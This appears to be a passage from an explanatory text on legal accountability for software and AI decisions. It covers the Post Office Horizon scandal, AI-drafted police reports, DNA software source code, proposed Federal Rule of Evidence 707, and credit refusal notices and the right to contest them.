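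In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of in Horizon. A few weeks later, Clarke heard of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems and advised the Post Office not to destroy them.

Fujitsu's support staff could also change a branch's data remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as if someone in the branch had entered it. A hash chain would not have exposed this, because an inserted transaction is a new entry. The log would have needed to identify the person who really made it.

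### The 2019 judgment and the quashed convictions

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. They obtained records that most criminal defendants had lacked, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He concluded that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The later version was better but still had a significant number of bugs.

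In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made prosecutions that depended on Horizon "an affront to the conscience of the court". The court upheld three other convictions because the Horizon data was not essential to them.

Individual appeals were slow, and many people were too exhausted or distrustful to bring one. By the spring of 2024 the courts had quashed only about 100 convictions. Parliament then quashed most of the rest by statute, without examining each case. This probably cleared some guilty people, but after so long there was often no reliable evidence to identify them.

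The statute did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume mainly covers the harm people suffered and their compensation, and Williams left the question of blame to a later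 volume.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made these prosecutions easier. Before 2000, as Harris (2025), in *The use of computer evidence in court*, explains, a court could admit a computer's records only after evidence about whether anyone had misused it and whether it had been working properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which repealed the old one. Courts now presume that computers "were operating correctly at the material time", in the words of Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The case for the presumption runs roughly as follows:

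1. Computers in ordinary use work properly nearly all the time.
2. When one fails, the user usually notices, or the real cause is a mistake in what somebody typed.
3. A defendant with a genuine complaint can therefore point to some sign of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was working.
4. Making the prosecution prove this in every case would cost a great deal and exclude few bad records.
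5. So a court should assume that a computer was working until someone offers evidence that it was not.

The software may be reliable in general, but a court needs to know how often the shortfalls it reports are false. Suppose there are 10,000 branches. In one year the software creates a large false shortfall in 20 of them, and staff steal from another 60. The accounts are free of false shortfalls in 99.8 per cent of branches, but investigators look only at the 80 branches with shortfalls, and in a quarter of those nobody stole anything. A court that convicted on the accounts alone would be wrong one time in four, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

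Users often cannot recognise a software fault. In the Horizon cases, subpostmasters noticed that money seemed to be missing, but a shortfall caused by a bug looks much the same as one caused by theft or a miscount. A defendant can point to signs of a fault only if she can see the records, yet the Horizon defendants needed evidence of a fault to obtain that data.

The best argument for keeping some form of the presumption that computers work correctly is the number of cases that use computer evidence. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that prosecutors now use it in everything from complex fraud to driving offences. Calling an engineer every time a motorist failed a breath test would soon overwhelm the courts, and most of the testimony would be routine.

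The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to satisfy it by explaining how the shop's tills worked, and Fujitsu would presumably have supplied a witness to vouch for Horizon. In *Hamilton*, the Court of Appeal mainly criticised failures of investigation and disclosure, and better disclosure would probably have helped Misra more than a certificate that the system was working.

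A group that included the barrister Paul Marshall suggested a compromise in 2021. The prosecution would first disclose standard documents about a system, such as its log of known errors and its security audits. It would have to prove the system was reliable only if those documents gave reason for doubt. This seems a better rule than the presumption, because the party that holds the records has to disclose them first. It would create little extra work for the owner of a well-maintained system, who should have such documents anyway.

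PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argue that the old rule and the presumption are out of date for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work exactly as its developer intended and still pick out the wrong person, just as Marsh's model worked properly when it gave Joan Pereira a score of 580. For such systems, a court needs to know the error rate in similar cases, and it hardly matters whether the computer was working properly.

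The government asked for views on reform from January to April 2025. In the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), it accepted that the law "must evolve to reflect the world we live in today". In September 2026 the government's website still listed the paper as a closed call for evidence, the label it uses until a department publishes a response.

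### How Draft One writes a police report

Defendants in the Horizon cases couldn't get logs that existed, but when AI drafts a police report, the most useful record may never exist. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how reports are drafted with Draft One, a product of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and body cameras. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. The officer selects the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and the report's length, and can add details by speaking or typing. A language model then writes a narrative, in the first person by default, with bracketed placeholders where the audio lacks something a report needs. The model works from the words and not the video, so it cannot describe a gesture unless someone mentions it.

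The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in the placeholders and sign a statement that it matches her recollection. Police forces can turn on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and the officer cannot submit the report until she removes them. Another requires her to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but a force can allow its use for both.

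The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. Officers pasted the text into their police force's own system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the officer had written. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports it had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its reports included a disclosure that staff could search for.

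An Axon product manager had told a panel that the company did not store the draft "by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon replied to the investigation by saying that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and that police forces have traditionally saved only the final version. But the first text in Draft One comes from a company's software, unlike the drafts an officer types herself, which nobody expects her to keep because the signed report is the one she has to defend. As EFF points out, if a Draft One report contains a false statement, the officer can blame the software and nobody can check whether that is true.

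Some prosecutors have avoided the problem. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept narratives written with AI.

### California's SB 524

California legislated in 2025. SB 524, now California's *Penal Code section 13663*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires every law enforcement agency in the state to do the following when AI writes all or part of an official report:

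- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that someone wrote it "fully or in part using artificial intelligence".
- The officer must sign it to verify that she reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the report came from.

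An earlier version of the law required the AI program to maintain the audit trail, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law gives this duty to the agency, which makes more sense because a court can hold an agency to account. Kate Chatfield of the state's public defenders' association supported the law because "police narratives become the default truth", according to a California Senate press release. The public will gain less from the law than defendants will, because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting such records.

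Axon has responded with a setting that keeps the original draft. It was due in December 2025 and is off unless an administrator turns it on, so police forces outside California can continue without saving drafts. An agency can also choose to delete drafts along with the recordings they are based on. This would break California law if the agency kept the report longer than the recording, and Axon advises agencies that do so to keep every draft indefinitely.

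### What a lawyer could learn from a saved first draft

Suppose Officer Dana Cole questions Sam Whitlock about a phone missing from a shop. When she suggests that he picked it up, he answers "yeah, yeah, listen" and says he never saw it. His lawyer later obtains the audio, the first draft of the report and the signed version, and compares them sentence by sentence.

| Sentence | In the audio? | In the first draft? | In the signed report? | Possible explanations |
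|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitlock admitted picking up the phone | Only "yeah" | Yes | Yes | The software misread "yeah", and Cole either agreed or didn't notice |
| Whitlock said he never saw the phone | Yes | Yes | No | Cole shortened the report, or cut a denial |
| Whitlock smelled of alcohol | No | No | Yes | Cole remembered it, or filled a placeholder with a guess |
| Whitlock reached for his waistband | No | Yes | Yes | Cole told the software, or the software made it up |

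The draft is useful for the first two sentences. Without it, the lawyer might assume that Cole herself had decided that Whitlock confessed, and he would never learn that she deleted Whitlock's denial. He can now ask her about both in court. Under the law, an AI draft is not an officer's statement, so he probably can't present its wording as something Cole once said, but he can ask why she changed it.

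The draft is much less helpful for working out where the sentence about the waistband came from. Axon doesn't store what an officer says or types when she adds details, only whether she added any. If the audit trail shows that Cole added nothing, the sentence probably came from the software. If she did add details, nobody can tell whether the waistband was one of them, because details from her memory look the same in the draft as details the software invented.

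A saved draft therefore lets the lawyer distinguish the software's wording from Cole's later edits, but not from what she remembered. Reading the draft may also have changed her memory. By the time of the trial, she might sincerely recall a confession because she has read about one several times. Agencies could reduce both problems by keeping the added details and asking officers to record their own short account before they see the draft. That would take some of the time the product is meant to save, and EFF describes the evidence that it saves any time as mixed.

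### State v. Pickett and access to source code

Sometimes software produces the incriminating evidence itself. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Police had found a gun and a ski mask carrying DNA from several people. Conventional analysis could not separate the mixture, so the state used TrueAllele, a program that calculates how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a particular person contributed to it than if he did not. The program linked Pickett to both items.

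The defendant's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. The developer, Cybergenetics, said the code was a trade secret and offered only an inspection under strict conditions, including a requirement to take notes by hand and liability of a million dollars if anything leaked. It also argued that reading the code would be pointless, because a reader covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through about 170,000 lines, and because published studies had already tested the program's accuracy.

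New Jersey's appeal court ordered disclosure of a DNA program's code under a protective order, which limits who can see the material. It held that a defendant must show a particular need for the code, and told judges to consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, how they can protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. The published studies did not persuade the court, partly because people connected with the developer had written many of them. The court also noted that independent reviewers had found problems in other DNA programs after gaining access to their code.

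The developer was right that testing is often more informative than reading code. If a laboratory runs 500 mixtures from known people through the program, it can measure how often the program implicates someone who didn't contribute to the mixture. But tests cover only the kinds of sample the laboratory thought to include. Reading the code can reveal a rule for unusual samples, and the defence can then test whether that rule affected the sample in the case. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted a secret formula because the defendant could check his answers, but Pickett had no comparable answers to check.

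Some courts disagree with the New Jersey court. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele, although the defence never saw the code.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if it is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it may not cover AI output that a party submits directly or through a witness who ran the system without knowing how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to that output.

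The federal judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025. Its evidence committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, summarised them in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* in May 2026. A few people saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

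Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right, since adding conditions can hardly make such evidence easier to use than it is with no rule. The committee still tightened the draft. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side and cover only "artificial intelligence".

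The evidence committee did not recommend adopting proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent committee sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft rule (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" Rule 707.

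The narrower wording would also exclude a system like Horizon. The revised draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting program that adds up a branch's cash does none of these. The rule would not give a defendant like Pickett the source code, because it governs what a court may admit, not what the other side must hand over. It would not bind state courts, which hear most American criminal cases. It would probably not apply to an AI-drafted police report either, since the officer testifies in person and prosecutors mostly use the report earlier, when they decide on charges and negotiate a plea.

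## Reasons for refusing credit

An American lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons, or offer to give them, without waiting for a complaint. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to ban discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it added a duty to tell refused applicants the specific reasons. Lenders usually do this in a letter called an adverse action notice. The duty also applies to decisions based on a machine-learning model.

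### What the letter must contain

The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, administers. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that she failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. So if Tolland Bank were American, Peter Lund could not simply copy "Score below cut-off" from the bank's log into Joan Pereira's letter.

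The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The lender may give any number of reasons, though the commentary warns that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender refers an application with a middling score to a loan officer, who then refuses it, the reasons must cover both the score and the officer's judgement.

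An older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, applies when the lender has used a credit report. The current text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used and name the bureau that supplied the report. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything wrong in it. She also receives the key factors that lowered her score, usually four at most, but these do not replace the lender's own reasons.

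The lender must also state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. This is almost the reverse of the SCHUFA ruling, which put the duty to explain on the bureau.

### Three aims that can conflict

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, identify three aims of these notices: to expose discrimination by revealing that a protected characteristic such as sex influenced the decision, to help people correct errors in their data, and to show people how to qualify later, which researchers call recourse.

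Congress expected the duty to give reasons to prevent discrimination mainly by deterring it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes a Senate report which argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". Deterrence works less well against a lender willing to lie. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citi to pay US$25.9 million after finding that staff had singled out credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames and given some of them false reasons for refusal. Even an honest letter describes only one applicant, so Pereira could not tell from hers whether Tolland lends to men with the same file.

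The reason for a refusal that best serves one aim can be useless for another. If a model counted an applicant's sex against her, that fact would not help her qualify, but it would be evidence that the lender had broken the law.

### Choosing reasons from a points-based score

Reasons for refusing credit are easiest to find when a score is a sum of points. Suppose Marsh's model awards points for four factors, and Tolland compares Pereira's points with the averages for two groups. The figures are invented.

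| Factor | Pereira | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 185 | 190 |
| Use of credit limits | 170 | 160 | 215 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Recent applications for credit | 140 | 130 | 135 |
| Total | 580 | 605 | 680 |

The commentary allows either comparison. Compared with applicants who barely passed, Pereira falls furthest short on payment history, by 35 points, and her use of credit limits is not a reason for refusal because she scored better on it than they did. Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall is in use of credit limits, at 45 points, followed by payment history at 40. If Tolland named only one factor, it would point her to her payment record under the first comparison and to her credit card balances under the second.

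Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with those near the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender said no. This seems right, since Pereira needed to match applicants who only just passed, not the average customer.

### Reasons from a machine-learning model

In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there may be no fixed points to compare. Lenders often use feature attribution instead, which gives each factor a share of the responsibility for the score. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A simple version works like this:

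1. The lender chooses a reference applicant, such as someone it only just approved.
2. It starts with that person's file and replaces the entries one at a time with the refused applicant's, noting how much the score changes at each step.
3. It repeats this for every order in which it could replace the entries, because the order affects how much each one seems to matter.
4. It averages the changes for each factor. The averages add up to the whole difference between the two scores, and the factors with the most harmful averages go into the letter.

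Twenty factors can be replaced in more than two quintillion orders, so software takes shortcuts or uses a sample of the orders. Many versions also average over a group of reference applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure of this kind that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. In their example, an applicant has four problems. A past delinquency (a failure to pay on time) adds 3 to the model's measure of risk, and several recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. In half of the orders in which the problems can be added, the short history comes after heavy use and is assigned the whole 4. In the other half it is assigned nothing, so its average is 2. Heavy use also averages 2.

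A letter with two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter would. If the heavy use was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to look for it.

Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed can also miss factors that matter. Some models add a penalty if either of two problems is present. When an applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would seem to matter.

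The main reason for a refusal can also depend on which other applicants the person is compared with. In a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), an applicant had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the main reason was the delinquency. With the same file and model, the main reason became her use of credit when she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

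A lender can follow a defensible method and still have considerable freedom to choose which reason comes first. An examiner would need to know which reference group the lender used, as well as which method.

### Whether changing the listed factor would help

Cheon and colleagues propose a different measure, the responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to one feature that would turn a refusal into an approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. She can reduce her number of loans or find a guarantor, but she cannot change her age.

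| Number of loans | Guarantor | Age | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 24 | Refuse (her present file) |
| 2 | No | 24 | Approve |
| 1 | No | 24 | Refuse |
| 0 | No | 24 | Approve |
| 3 | Yes | 24 | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | 24 | Approve |
| 1 | Yes | 24 | Approve |
| 0 | Yes | 24 | Approve |

If she changes only her number of loans, she can reach three other files, and the model approves two of them, so the score for loans is 2/3. If she changes only the guarantor, she can reach one other file, which the model approves, so the score for the guarantor is 1. The score for age is 0. The last three rows don't count towards any score because they require two changes.

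The example also shows that an applicant can act on a reason with a score above zero and still be refused. If her letter listed "number of loans" and she paid off two of the three, the model would refuse her again. The calculation also assumes that every possible change is equally likely, although repaying a loan may be much easier than finding a guarantor. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender could adjust the score for the difficulty of each change.

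They then tested standard notices on three public sets of lending data. They trained models to predict repayment and gave every refused applicant up to four reasons, chosen by SHAP or another method. These are the results for logistic regression, the simplest of their models:

| Data | Refused applicants who could win approval by changing one feature | SHAP notices listing no such feature | Same figure after excluding features nobody can change |
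|---|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

LIME, another method, which fits a simpler model around each applicant, did worse than SHAP on the home-equity data, where 92.7 per cent of its notices listed no useful feature in this sense. With XGBoost, a more complex model, between 43 and 99 per cent of SHAP notices still listed no useful feature, depending on the data.

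The attribution method is only part of the problem. In the home-equity data, 22.2 per cent of refused applicants could not have won approval whatever they changed, and another 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two features together. No list of single features could have given those 59 per cent a change that was enough by itself. For the other 41 per cent, changing one feature would have been enough, and SHAP identified such a feature for a little over half of them, or 22.7 per cent of all refused applicants. It did much worse on the German data, where almost three quarters of refused applicants had such a feature and SHAP identified it for none of them.

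People may also need to know how far to change something, and in which direction. In a further test on the largest dataset, the model would have approved one applicant if she cut her use of available credit from 99 per cent to 66 per cent, but not if she cut it to 55 per cent. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have won him approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7 per cent of notices listed any feature that would reliably help if the applicant changed it in the direction most people would expect.

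These figures come from the researchers' own models, not from letters that lenders sent. They measure what a notice could do for someone who followed it, but not what recipients understand or do. The researchers also counted a change as possible unless it broke an obvious limit, such as making someone younger, so real applicants probably have fewer options than the figures suggest.

Cheon and colleagues would list only responsive features and would withhold the usual explanation from people whose result cannot change, alerting developers or regulators instead. An American lender could not do this under the present rules, because it must give everyone it refuses the principal reasons, including reasons they can do nothing about. Responsiveness scores would work better as an addition to the refusal letter. The lender could state why it refused the loan, and then say separately which changes,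 if any, would have led to approval.

### Tests of accuracy that disagree

A reason can be accurate even if it is useless to the applicant. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents how the model behaved, and Regulation B in effect requires faithful explanations. But Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

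In one example, a model uses four features and gives a decision 20 points of support. Each explanation names two of the features. The sufficiency test keeps only the named features and measures how much support the decision loses. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features and measures the loss.

| Explanation | Features named | Support lost when only these remain (lower is better) | Support lost when these are removed (higher is better) |
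|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A ranks first on sufficiency and B ranks first on comprehensiveness. A third test, infidelity, measures how well an explanation's numbers predict the effect of changing the features. The explanation that names features 1 and 2 ranks first on infidelity but last on the other two tests.

The example is artificial, so it proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they happen in lending. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they check different claims. A refusal letter that names payment history and use of credit could mean that these two factors were enough to cause the refusal, or that the application would have done much better without them. Either claim could be called "faithful", so the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

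The claim about what would have happened without the factors seems more useful for a refusal letter, because applicants read the letter to find out what kept them from getting the loan. A lender that tells an examiner its reasons passed a faithfulness test should at least say which test it used and why that test suits the letter.

### What Pereira would learn

Tolland's letter to Pereira named the missed payment, but the law would have allowed a less specific reason. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and the closest reason on it is "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

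| Wording | Acceptable under Regulation B? | What Pereira learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below 600" | No | Nothing that she can check |
| "Payment history" | Uncertain | Something about her past payments counted against her |
| "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" | Yes, if it was the real reason | Someone reported that she failed to pay on time |
| "One missed payment, reported by your phone company" | Yes, and more than the rule requires | Which entry to check |

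It is unclear whether "payment history" is an adequate reason. The commentary allows brief labels such as "length of residence", but it also requires a lender to disclose delinquent debts when they are the reason for a refusal. Pereira could take the label to mean that she had not borrowed for long enough, rather than that she had missed a payment.

She could not tell from either "payment history" or the checklist wording that the entry is false. The checklist wording should make her suspicious if she has always paid on time, but if she was once late with a different bill, she may assume the bank means that one and look no further. To find the phone company's entry, she would have to use the other part of the letter, which names Fenwick and mentions the free report, and then read the report closely.

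The reason would also pass any sensible test of faithfulness, because these tests compare an explanation with the model, not with what happened in Pereira's life, and the model did deduct 40 points for a missed payment. A responsiveness score could make matters worse. If Marsh classed past payments as something an applicant cannot change, the missed payment would score 0 and drop off a list of things to act on, even though correcting it would raise Pereira's credit score to 620 and get her over the cut-off.

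A better rule for errors would require the lender to identify the entry behind each reason, with its source and date. Tolland already has this information in its audit trail, so including it would take little effort. Pereira would still have to prove that she had paid, and for that she may need access to evidence beyond a stated reason.

### How often credit files are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in American credit files is a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, in which 1,001 people checked their reports from the three national bureaus with help from a member of the research team. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might affect their score and disputed it. After the bureaus responded, 13 per cent saw their score change, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category. Roughly one person in 20 had a change of more than 25 points, so an error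 as damaging as Pereira's is uncommon but not extremely rare.

The study counted an error as confirmed only when a bureau changed the report after a dispute, so it missed errors that nobody noticed or that bureaus wrongly refused to correct. It is also more than a decade old. In a 2021 project by the magazine Consumer Reports, 34 per cent of nearly 6,000 volunteers found an error. However, people who suspect a mistake are probably more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors were in personal details such as an old address.

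Harmful errors should be more common among refused applicants than among the general public, since errors that lower scores push some applicants below the cut-off. The refusal letter is therefore a good place to prompt people to check their credit reports. But participants in the 2013 study had a researcher guide them through their reports, while someone who receives a letter with a reason chosen from a checklist usually has to manage alone.

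### Examiners and enforcement

An applicant can't tell whether her lender's reasons are the real ones, so checking them falls mostly to regulators. CFPB examiners have told some lenders with complex models to test whether their methods for identifying reasons pick out the true principal ones. The examiners are right to ask for this, but because faithfulness tests disagree, a lender could choose one that its method is likely to pass.

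Lenders have also used information that customers would not expect. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued CompuCredit, a credit card company, alleging that it had cut people's credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A cardholder given a vague reason such as "purchasing history" would have had little idea which purchases had counted against her.

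### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer law. In 2022 it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if that reason was inaccurate. If a lender refused someone credit because its model counted her profession against her, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. A lender that closed an account because of where the customer shopped would probably have to name the type of business or give similar detail.

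The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew while it reviewed its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

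The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, and much of the 2023 circular restated the regulation. Under the official comments on the sample forms, lenders still may not tick the closest listed reason if it is inaccurate. The commentary still requires them to describe the factors actually scored, with no exemption for complex models. Lenders have lost the bureau's examples of how much detail is enough, which matter most for unusual data such as shopping habits.

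### What the 2026 rule removed

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes in the final rule, which appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it restricts special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Most significantly, it removes the "effects test", the basis for claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice unjustifiably harms a protected group even if the lender applies the same criteria to everyone and intends no harm.

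The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, but adopted it (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). It now says that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. Courts may disagree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

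The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination. Pereira would get the same letter as before, but some letters may now be less useful as evidence. Suppose a model marks people down for "length of residence" and so refuses a large share of recent immigrants. An applicant given that reason could once have used it to begin a claim that the factor unjustifiably harmed people of her national origin. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and an accurate letter about length of residence does little to prove that.

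States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay US$2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its underwriting model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that some of the reasons the company gave for refusals were inaccurate.

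## The right to contest a decision

To contest a decision is to challenge it before a person or body that can change it. Joan Pereira's letter explains that Tolland Bank refused her a loan because a missed payment lowered her score, but the explanation doesn't change the decision. In a human reconsideration, someone at the bank looks at her case again. An appeal goes to someone with authority over whoever made the decision, such as a tribunal. If she wins, the remedy may be a corrected record, a fresh decision or compensation.

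People can get one of these without the others. Under American credit reporting law, Pereira could dispute the entry with Fenwick, which would generally have 30 days to investigate. If Fenwick deleted the entry, her file would be accurate, but Tolland would not have to reconsider its refusal, so she would have to apply again.

### Arguments for a right to contest

American proposals for regulating automated decisions have mostly relied on impact assessments and audits, which examine a system as a whole. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people also need an individual right to challenge decisions, modelled on due process.

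The traditional arguments for due process apply fairly well to automated decisions. Pereira knows that she paid the bill and neither company does, so listening to her would make the decision more accurate. An organisation that may have to defend a decision has a reason to make it carefully. Giving her a hearing also shows her respect, even if she loses. The US Constitution requires due process only from government, so a right against a bank would have to come from legislation. But Congress has already made private companies hear some disputes, for example over credit card charges.

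One objection is that an audit can correct an error for thousands of people at once, while individual challenges leave the work to people who may have little time or money. Kaminski and Urban want the right to contest in addition to system-wide rules. A challenge to one decision can also help other people because it may uncover a systemic error, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. An audit that found 98 per cent of Fenwick's files accurate would not help Pereira.

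Kaminski and Urban classify ways of contesting decisions along two axes. A law can set out precise rules or a general standard, and it can concentrate on procedure or also say what the person is entitled to. They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws:

| | Precise rules | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly procedure | US copyright takedowns: a platform removes material after a complaint, and the uploader can ask for it back | GDPR: a right to contest solely automated decisions, with little detail on how |
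| Procedure and a substantive right | US credit card disputes: the law defines billing errors and sets deadlines for correcting them | EU "right to be forgotten": a search engine weighs a person's privacy against the public interest |

The credit card model seems best suited to Pereira's problem. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A similar rule for credit files could stop a bureau from counting a disputed entry before checking it. This would work for entries that are simply true or false. A dispute over whether Peter Lund judged an irregular income fairly would need a general standard, because no rule could list all the relevant facts.

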